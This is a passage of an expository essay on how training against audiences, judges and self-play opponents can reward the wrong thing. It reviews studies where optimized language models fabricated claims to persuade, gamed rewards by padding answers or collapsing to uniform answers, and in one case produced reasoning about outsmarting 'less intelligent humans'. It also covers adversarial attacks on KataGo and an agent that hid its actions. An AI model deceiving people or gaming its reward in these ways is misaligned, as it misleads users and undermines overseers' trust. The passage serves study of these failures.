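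The two decisions were opposite, though the evidence was similar. Both models did well on measures of usefulness and badly on a quality that users might not notice. In 2026 OpenAI had tests for that quality and based its decision on them. The 2025 promise may have contributed, but an agent that hides its actions is also more serious than a chatbot that flatters, and Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving across the industry.

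OpenAI also compared models with their predecessors in 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was not reliable enough to release safely. OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The important difference from 2025 is that OpenAI compared the versions on deception and on staying within the task, as well as on usefulness.

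### Twenty simulated customers

OpenAI changed several things at once in its update, and outsiders can't rerun it. El and Zou (2025) studied the effect of an audience's choices in a simulation small enough to repeat, in *Moloch's Bargain*, which they presented at ICML in 2026. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

In the simulated market study, researchers trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in every task.

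For each source text, the model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 people who each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. Many of the personas came from fiction, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou kept the message that the majority preferred and trained the model to imitate it. In a second method, which they call *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict the personas' thoughts.

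El and Zou then gave the original and trained models 1,024 new source texts per task. They used the simulated audience to compare the models' messages, and asked GPT-4o to look for faults in each message alone. These separate checks, or *probes*, provide the absolute measurement. With text feedback, the trained Qwen beat its original version in 50.5% of comparisons in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama's figures were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. The shares of messages with faults were:

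| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| "Disinformation" in speeches | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

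Nine of the ten comparisons in the table show an increase. The exception is Llama on social media, where posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's results in sales also fit the theory poorly, because misrepresentation increased but sales barely rose.

### Large percentages from small numbers

The paper is best known for a 188.6% increase in disinformation. That figure is for Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is for Llama, whose deceptive pitches rose from about 23 to 27.

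The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation in sales pitches is too small to rely on. El and Zou ran the probe three times on each model. In two of the runs, it flagged 2.54% of pitches from both the original Llama and the trained one, so the whole increase came from the other run. The paper's summary also pairs the 14.0% with a 6.3-point gain in sales, but the method that produced that gain was a different one, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

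Qwen's social media result is stronger. By a rough calculation, the difference between 17 and 49 posts is about four standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The choice of audience can't affect the untrained Qwen's posts, yet the probe flagged 2.70% of them in this experiment, compared with 1.66% in the first. After text feedback the rate was 4.79% in both experiments, so the higher starting rate reduced the increase from 189% to 77%. It would be fairer to say that the rate roughly doubled than to quote either percentage.

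The same check weakens the most prominent contrary result. Llama's rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with the first audience but only from 5.86% to 5.66% with the second, so training probably changed it little.

Populist language and misrepresentation rose on average with both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in speeches did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%, although the trained models won at least as often as before overall. In sales, Qwen with text feedback won 50.5% of comparisons with the first audience, and its misrepresentation rose by 40%. With the second audience, it won 57.8%, and its misrepresentation rose by only 6%. If success required deception, the larger gain in sales should have come with the larger increase in misrepresentation.

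El and Zou also report a strong correlation between winning and misbehaviour in eight of ten cases. Each correlation is based on at most three points (the original model and the two training methods), so it adds little to the results in the table.

The results also depend on what the probes count. The disinformation probe flags any message with a number or quantitative claim that is not in the source. It catches a post about a bombing in Quetta that gave 80 deaths where the article had "at least 78". It would also flag a correct figure that the model got from elsewhere, but miss an invented quotation. The populism probe flags charged phrases such as "take back", which can appear in a truthful speech. The misrepresentation probe, based on American consumer law, is closer to what a customer would care about. One pitch it was meant to catch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the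 product description did not mention silicone.

People who checked 100 of the probes' verdicts agreed with 88. That level of agreement is good enough for measuring common faults but leaves doubt about rare ones. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, it would produce about ten false alarms per 1,024 pitches, roughly as many flags as it raised in total on the original Qwen's pitches. The check used only ten negative examples for each probe, too few to detect an error rate of that size.

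The gain in persuasion does seem to carry over to people. Human participants chose between pitches by the original Llama and the trained one, and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). El and Zou put the probability of such a result arising by chance below one in a thousand, but they treated all the choices as independent. The choices came from only 38 people and concerned 49 products, so the true uncertainty is larger. The participants also had no product description to check the pitches against, and the experiment did not measure whether they chose the false pitches in particular.

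### Whether competition is to blame

There is a straightforward way in which choosing winners could spread falsehoods. Suppose a share p of the model's drafts contain an invented detail, and a draft with one beats a draft without one with probability w. If the developer keeps the winner of each pair, the share of winners with an invented detail is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w

With p at 2% and w at 70%, the share rises to 2.8%. If the audience doesn't care about the detail, w is 50% and the share stays at 2%. The share can rise even if nobody in the audience likes lies, because a silicone case sounds better than a case of unknown material, and an audience that can't see the product description has no reason to penalise the claim.

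The formula also implies that one round of choosing between two drafts cannot quite double the rate of a fault, even if the draft with invented details always wins. Yet when Qwen only imitated the winning posts, disinformation more than doubled, from 1.66% to 3.97%. The low starting measurement may explain this, or fine-tuning may make a model less careful whatever it imitates. Qwen's sales results suggest the second explanation, because after imitating winners it won just 50.1% of comparisons, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

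El and Zou could have separated these explanations by training another copy of each model on a randomly chosen draft from every pair. If faults had risen as much in that copy, the audience's preferences would not be the cause. They did not include this control, so their results show that faults often rose after training on an audience's choices, but not that the choices caused the rise.

A later study, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), gives a reason for the control. The researchers fine-tuned agents on dialogues graded for deception, in one case to favour the business and in another to favour honesty. In a condition without the incentive to deceive, the agents' lies succeeded 41% of the time before training. Afterwards they succeeded 77% of the time in the agents trained to favour the business and 76% in those trained to favour honesty.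 The researchers therefore attribute the change to the fine-tuning itself rather than the direction of the reward.

The same study found no clear increase in how often agents lied when training rewarded business success. Untrained agents with an incentive to deceive lied 51% of the time, and these rewards raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, which could be chance. Fine-tuning for honesty, combined with a reward for the outcome, lowered it to 40%. The researchers caution that these findings depend on the amount of training, so longer training might have produced a rise.

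More deception does not always win more contests. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for work and deceived in more than 84% of single-round contests without any encouragement. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more densely deceptive but did not improve win rates. One group of strong models won 80% of multi-round contests when the rules did not mention deception and 66% when the rules allowed it.

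Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, provide the best test of whether rivalry is necessary, because their audience never chose between two speakers. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence for each trial. A larger Qwen model played a juror and stated how likely it was to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct format, the reward was

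reward = juror's final belief in conviction − juror's initial belief

After 100 steps of training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor moved a stubborn juror from 10% to 96% on average, compared with 59% before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, almost all trials with the stubborn juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who started at 50%.

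Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO, so the prosecutor's attempts were still compared with one another. But the prosecutor had no rival competing for the juror's vote, and the juror's belief was measured on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. This absolute scale measured only persuasion, and it did not prevent the prosecutor from fabricating. Fabrication also increased much more than in the simulated market, though the training was more intensive and a prosecutor's job is more partisan than a copywriter's.

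Logical arguments were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so were fabrication and misrepresentation, and the reward did not depend on whether the methods were honest. Much of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. In one trial the prosecutor claimed, without support from the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of a killing. Wei and colleagues later showed models such claims along with the evidence and asked whether the claims were true. The models got worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, even though the fabrications became more obvious.

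Wei and colleagues tried using the list of evidence in training as a fixed standard for honesty. Their best compromise between persuasion and honesty combined written guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations to imitate, and a penalty in the reward for misaligned strategies. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest when they had to persuade.

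## Training against a moving opponent

The juror in the Old Bailey experiment stayed the same while the prosecutor trained. In self-play and related methods, the opponent changes too, so a model that wins 60% of its games in each of two months may have faced opponents of very different strength. Researchers first studied this problem in *coevolution*, simulated evolution in which populations of programs compete. The computer copies the programs that win most often, with small random changes called mutations, and deletes the rest.

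### The Red Queen effect

In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders. Suppose the pursuers catch the evaders half the time in both generation 10 and generation 500. Both sides may have become much more skilful, or both may have got worse. They may have gone through a series of tricks and counter-tricks and ended up where they began. In 1995 Cliff and Miller discussed this problem as the *Red Queen effect*, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen had used the same image in 1973 to explain why groups of species go extinct at a constant rate, however much time they have had to adapt.

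In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) evolved two populations of 20 rock, paper, scissors players against each other. Each player had three numbers that set its probability of choosing each move. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, because no opponent can exploit it. But whenever one population played more paper, the other gained by playing more scissors, and the first then gained by playing more rock. The populations cycled back to their starting point about every 40 generations. Selection always favoured the players that did best against their current opponents, yet the players never got better overall.

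### The numbers game

It is hard to study this effect in chess or in a chase, because nobody knows the players' true ability. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, avoided the problem with "number games". In the simplest one, each player is a number and the larger number wins. The number is the player's true quality, but the algorithm sees only wins and losses. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, writes a player's perceived fitness as

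fitness of x = (sampled opponents smaller than x) / (all sampled opponents)

A player with a value of 70 has a fitness of 0.75 against opponents of 40, 55, 65 and 90, but a fitness of 0 against opponents of 75, 80, 85 and 95. Richter notes that perceived fitness would match true fitness if the sample of opponents were large and evenly spread over the whole scale. Against opponents spread evenly from 0 to 100, a player of 70 wins 70% of its games, so its win rate is an absolute measure, but in a real run the opponents' values cluster together and change over time.

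The two sides can also lose contact with each other, which researchers call *disengagement*. One version of the game stores each player as a string of 100 ones and zeros and counts the ones. Suppose the players in population A have about 90 ones and those in population B about 60. Every A beats every B, so all the A players have perfect fitness, all the B players have none, and selection has nothing to work with. Mutation continues, and it does more harm than good to a strong player, because a string with 90 ones has nine times as many ones to lose as zeros to convert. If each digit flips with a probability of 0.5% per generation, the average value becomes

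value after n generations = 50 + (starting value − 50) × 0.99ⁿ

After 50 generations, A has fallen from 90 to 74 and B from 60 to 56, but A still wins nearly every game. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) likewise warns that near-optimal populations are likely to degenerate once contact is lost.

Quality can fall even when every game is close. In another version, each player has two numbers, and higher is better for both. When two players meet, only the number on which they are closer decides the game. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analyse this rule, which allows the following sequence:

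| Player | Why it beats the player above | Sum of its numbers |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | | 20 |
| (11, 8) | First numbers are closer, and 11 beats 10 | 19 |
| (9, 9) | Second numbers are closer, and 9 beats 8 | 18 |
| (10, 7) | First numbers are closer, and 10 beats 9 | 17 |
| (8, 8) | Second numbers are closer, and 8 beats 7 | 16 |

Each newcomer beats its predecessor, but after four wins both numbers have dropped from 10 to 8. The first player would easily beat the last, but an algorithm that compares only neighbours does not detect this. The same rule also produces cycles. For example, (6, 3) beats (5, 5), (5, 5) beats (3, 4), and (3, 4) beats (6, 3).

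Funes and Pujals showed that such a decline is possible but not typical. They studied an algorithm that makes a random change to a player and keeps the new version if it beats the old one. From (10, 10), changes to (11, 12) and (11, 8) both win, and their average is (11, 10). Averaged over all winning changes, both numbers rise, so the algorithm makes steady progress despite the circles. It drifts at random only in a game where the winning changes cancel out exactly. In some games, which Funes and Pujals call deceiving, the average winning change leads to players that lose to their own ancestors. Training can therefore make progress in a game with circles, as long as the changes that win are usually improvements.

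### Old opponents, cross-play and leagues

The simplest remedy is to keep old opponents and replay them. In a *hall of fame*, the algorithm stores the best player of each generation and makes new players face a sample of these as well as their current rivals. The player (9, 9) would then face (10, 10) and lose. Replay detects forgetting, but not a weakness that no stored player exploits. As the archive grows, current rivals also make up a smaller share of the games. Players evolved with a hall of fame have lost to players evolved without one, even though they had improved more steadily against their own ancestors. Funes and Pujals proved that in a perfectly balanced game, requiring each new player to beat a fixed number of past winners doesn't stop the wandering.

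Old opponents don't necessarily help a population that has lost contact either, because it may beat or lose to all of them. Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to stop rewarding opponents for winning every time. If x is an opponent's success on a scale from 0 to 1, its fitness becomes

fitness = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

When λ is 0.75, an opponent with a success of 0.75 gets the maximum fitness of 1, while one with a success of 1 gets 0.89. This favours opponents that the other side can sometimes beat, so the results still provide some information.

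*Cross-play* is a way to check a run after it ends. Cliff and Miller took the best player from each generation, had it play the best opponents from all earlier generations, and drew the results as a grid of light and dark squares. Steady progress shows up as smooth shading, because players beat distant ancestors by more than recent ones. Regular circling should show up as diagonal stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots of this kind. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular stripes. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of circling, but Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can produce it too. Cross-play is therefore good for confirming steady progress but much less useful for explaining why progress is missing.

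Cross-play also covers only opponents from the same run. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, against current competitors, from historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, against new ones. Cross-play can measure the first two. Simione and Nolfi wrote that competitive coevolution experiments had not yet shown long-term global progress, and that populations most often abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies. But programs that learned chess and Go by self-play had already beaten strong outside opponents by then, so this outcome is not inevitable.

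A changing opponent may even be worse to train against than a weak one. *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, by Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, tries to explain earlier findings that players evolved against random strategies generalised better than players evolved against each other. Random strategies are mostly bad but varied, so a player can't raise its win rate by exploiting the habits of one current rival. If the strategies are always drawn the same way, a given win rate also means the same thing throughout the run.

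DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, combined several of these remedies in a *league*. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, where some armies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Its main agents played about a third of their games against themselves and most of the rest against earlier players, more often choosing those that were hard to beat. If each opponent is weighted by the square of the agent's chance of losing to it, an opponent that wins half its games is chosen 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth.

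The league also contained *exploiters*. Some trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, and did not have to play well against anyone else. Others looked for weaknesses in the whole league. An exploiter can expose a fault that replay misses, because it is trained to find faults that ordinary rivals may not happen to exploit. Exploiters can still miss faults, and self-play has left weaknesses even in superhuman Go programs. DeepMind also had AlphaStar play people on the game's public server, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players. Its human opponents had not trained in the league, so these games tested global progress.

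### SPIN and self-rewarding models

A language model can also train against an earlier version of itself. In *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, the previous version of the model answers a set of prompts. The new version then learns to prefer the answers in a fixed dataset to those of the previous version. The loss is the same as in DPO, and the dataset's answer is always the chosen one.

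The opponent changes every round, but the target answers stay the same. Once the model's answers are distributed like those in the dataset, it has nothing left to learn, so the dataset limits how much it can improve. The average score on six fixed tests rose from 58.1% to 60.8% in the first round, then to 62.1%, 63.0% and 63.2%. The gain per round shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2, as expected for a model approaching a fixed target. Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human, but their main experiment used a dataset of conversations generated by ChatGPT, so the model was learning to write like an older chatbot.

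*Self-rewarding* models have a weaker anchor to an outside standard. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta (2024) first used a few thousand examples from people to teach Llama 2 70B to answer prompts and grade answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of 5 using a rubric. DPO trained it to prefer the highest-graded answer over the lowest-graded one, and the new version repeated the process. The rubric gave each answer an absolute grade, but the model was grading its own work, and training used only the order of the grades.

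Yuan and colleagues did use outside measures to evaluate the model:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of an answer, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement of its grades with people's rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

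GPT-4 Turbo's answers stayed the same, so the rise in the win rate reflects a real change in how the judge rated the model. The model also became slightly better at grading, which counts against the worry that a model judging itself must quickly become unreliable. But its answers more than doubled in length, and it solved fewer mathematics problems. Three rounds are also too few to show what happens later.

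### Inventing the questions as well

In R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), a model trains without any outside questions or answers. Two copies of it take different roles. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver attempts each problem several times. Whatever answer the Solver gives most often counts as correct. If a share p of the attempts agree with that answer, the Challenger's reward, before penalties for repetition, is

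reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

The reward is highest when half the attempts agree and zero when all of them do. Like Cartlidge and Bullock's formula, it favours an opponent that is difficult but not overwhelming, which keeps either side from getting so far ahead that the other stops learning.

It also pushes the Challenger towards problems where the majority answer is less reliable. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the majority answers against GPT-4o's. The share that was correct fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third, so by then training was rewarding wrong answers on more than a third of the problems.

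The model still improved on fixed tests. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 42.6% to 48.1% in the first round, but only to 48.4% and 49.1% in the next two. The problems were getting harder, so the falling label accuracy doesn't mean that the Solver was getting worse. Wrong labels may also do only limited harm as long as correct ones are more common. But in longer runs, models of every size eventually lost some of their gains, the smaller ones sooner.

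Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in the same year, has a much firmer anchor because it checks answers by running code. One model both invents small programming tasks and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The model gets a higher reward for inventing harder tasks, but none for inventing tasks it always or never solves.

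A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on a combined average of programming and mathematics tests. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had trained only on code. Each answer is checked by running code, so attempts that agree on a wrong output get no reward, whereas R-Zero would treat that output as correct. But this check doesn't cover the model's reasoning. When the researchers trained a Llama model with the same method, its reasoning included a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", which no program test would penalise.

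### Elo-Evolve

Many tasks have no program that can check the answers, and Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, use a set of opponents instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by having it compete with three other models. They gave these opponents starting ratings of 1400, 1700 and 2000, based on size and estimated ability. A fourth model, Qwen3-14B, judged each pair of answers. The trained model got a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and its Elo rating changed accordingly. The probability of meeting opponent k was proportional to

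exp(−|R − R_k| / T)

where R is the trained model's rating, R_k is the opponent's, and T controls the variety. With T at 20, an opponent 100 points away is about 150 times less likely to come up than one with an equal rating. With T at 2000, the difference is only 5%.

Only the trained model evolves, although the paper describes this as coevolution. To save computing time, Zhao and colleagues had the opponents answer all the training prompts in advance and stored the answers. The mix of opponents changes as the model's rating rises, but each opponent's answers stay the same.

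They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, whose standard comparator is GPT-4 Turbo, and with MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers out of 10. After 500 training steps, the scores were:

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-1.5B only | 37.6% | 35.7% | 7.76 |
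| Against Qwen2.5-14B only | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B only | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Elo-Evolve | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

Elo-Evolve raised the plain win rate by 18 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 4, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. Zhao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving no reward to answers over 300 words longer than the opponent's, but that still allowed a lot of padding. Ordinary training on a reward model's scores reached an adjusted rate less than a point lower, a difference well within the test's sampling error. On MT-Bench, the model ended up where it had started. Neither test has an answer key, so the results don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

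In a longer run with T at 20, the model came to face almost only its highest-rated opponent, Qwen3-8B. This run reached the highest Elo rating, 2400, but by step 900 its AlpacaEval win rate had fallen from 50.8% to 43.6%. The run with T at 200 reached only 2300 but kept a more varied set of opponents, and Zhao and colleagues report that it performed well throughout.

The paper attributes the fall to a deterioration in Qwen3-8B itself. But Qwen3-8B's answers were stored before training began, so they could not get worse. The decline the paper cites, from 8.15 to 7.86 on MT-Bench, is that of a model trained against Qwen3-8B. A likelier explanation is that this model learned to beat one set of answers according to one judge, and that this stopped helping it against GPT-4 Turbo. If so, the model drifted in the opposite direction to its rating.

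The judge was also poor. Zhao and colleagues tested it on creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5, and report that its comparisons contained 4.5 times less noise than its scores. But the scores were a weak baseline, since they had almost no relation to the experts' grades. When the experts' grades for two texts differed by one point, the judge picked the better text 55% of the time. When they differed by four points, the largest possible gap, it did so 56% of the time, though this figure comes from only 53 pairs. A model that trains against such a judge for hundreds of steps has many chances to learn its quirks.

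### When agreement replaces accuracy

Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) tracked true accuracy over a long run of a related method. As in R-Zero, a model attempted each mathematics problem many times and was rewarded for matching its own majority answer, but the problems came from existing datasets with known answers. The researchers kept those answers out of training and used them only to measure progress.

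At first the model improved about as much as one trained on the correct answers. Later its accuracy collapsed while its training reward rose to nearly the maximum, so a developer who saw only the reward would have thought the model was at its best. It had learned to give the same answer to every problem, which earned a high reward because its attempts always agreed.

Shafayat and colleagues found they could avoid the collapse by stopping training early, when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers began to fall. Using majority answers from an earlier, frozen version of the model as labels also helped. Those labels contained mistakes too, but the model being trained could no longer change them by changing its own answers.

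## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a weak player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Because the rules decide the winner, a program that trains by playing itself, such as KataGo, can't earn a high score merely by agreeing with itself, as the mathematics model did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is stronger than any human. Yet this opponent plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

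### How KataGo learns from its own games

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu introduced in 2019, was then the strongest Go program available to the public. Wu explains how it works in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each side is to win. A search then tries out the promising moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would choose.

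KataGo plays large numbers of games against itself in this way. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search chose. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions that KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this version plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

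Self-play can correct weaknesses in KataGo's play. If KataGo has a bad habit, its opponent will sometimes find a move that punishes it. Training makes that move more common, so KataGo has to learn an answer. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, such as choosing rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. But the classic proof assumes that each player can find the best possible reply to everything the other has done so far. KataGo isn't guaranteed to find that reply, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions and KataGo learns only from those that come up in its games.

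Researchers also had a reason to expect few cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) among strong players. In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. Weak players have many different bad habits and may beat one another in cycles, but the better of two strong players should almost always be the favourite.

### An opponent with one purpose

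Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version each time it won often enough. Like AlphaStar's exploiters, it only had to beat its current opponent.

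The first adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game is over when both players pass, and under the rules used in these games, an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

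KataGo had trained on these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its features for human-style play. This counts against some people's suspicion that KataGo was only following the human custom of agreeing to remove hopeless stones before counting. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against this repaired version, and it found a much more serious weakness. It also beat KataGo without the repair:

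| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

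### Why KataGo loses the ring

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The adversary first builds a group of its own and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides, and KataGo must act to save it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that KataGo has many chances to do so. But KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point and removes the whole ring from the board. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

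Wu suspects that the network relies on rules of thumb that fail for rings. For example, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to an eye, the eye is normally false and won't protect the group. In a ring, however, stones that look cut off from each other may be connected around the ring, so the eye may be real. People also misjudge this at first, but they usually understand it after a short explanation. Wu adds that nobody is entirely sure why neural networks get it wrong.

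### From the adversary to the amateurs and back

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of ratings can represent this circle. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 Elo points above the world's best player. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so a rating based only on those games would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above the best human.

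Wang and colleagues estimated how strong this version of KataGo was relative to professionals without arranging a match between them. They compared it through a chain of other programs, including ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. That method assumes that strength is transitive, which the adversary's results contradict.

There is little doubt about KataGo's strength in ordinary games, though. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes its match against Shin, the world's strongest professional, who received a two-stone handicap and a time advantage to make the chances roughly equal. Shin won 2–1.

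The circle is strong evidence against relying on Czarnecki and colleagues' claim when looking for weaknesses. The claim may still describe players who all try to play good Go fairly well, since the adversary is not a strong player by any other measure. But a strong program's record against such players doesn't show how it will do against an opponent trained to find its faults.

### A mistake that both players make

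Other programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs trained by self-play. These rates are low, but the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its opponents repeatedly played moves it did not expect.

People adapted the attack better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. *Human games* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Pelrine even beat a KataGo program after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have used the same attack to beat more programs.

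Self-play can fail to correct such a mistake because both players make it. Suppose a ring appears in one of KataGo's training games, and both copies wrongly rate it as safe. One copy doesn't defend the ring and the other doesn't attack it, so it survives to the end, and the result seems to confirm the rating. If no ring appears, the game contains no information about rings.

Such a fault hardly affects ratings either. Suppose rings decide one game in 10,000, and a new version that understands them wins all of those games instead of half. Its win rate against the old version rises from 50% to 50.005%. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 400 million games, and KataGo's training site bases its ratings on about 2 million. According to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. The site uses a variety of networks to avoid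 rock-paper-scissors effects, but this can't reveal a fault that all of them share.

KataGo's self-play had a sound absolute standard throughout, because the rules determined the true winner of every game. But that standard applied only to the games KataGo played, and those games rarely tested this skill. Professionals and enthusiasts also used KataGo for years without exposing the problem. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it before.

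### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

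In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences. For the first defence, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. For the second, they built a new program around a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models.

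In every case they trained new attackers against the finished defence:

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
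| | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

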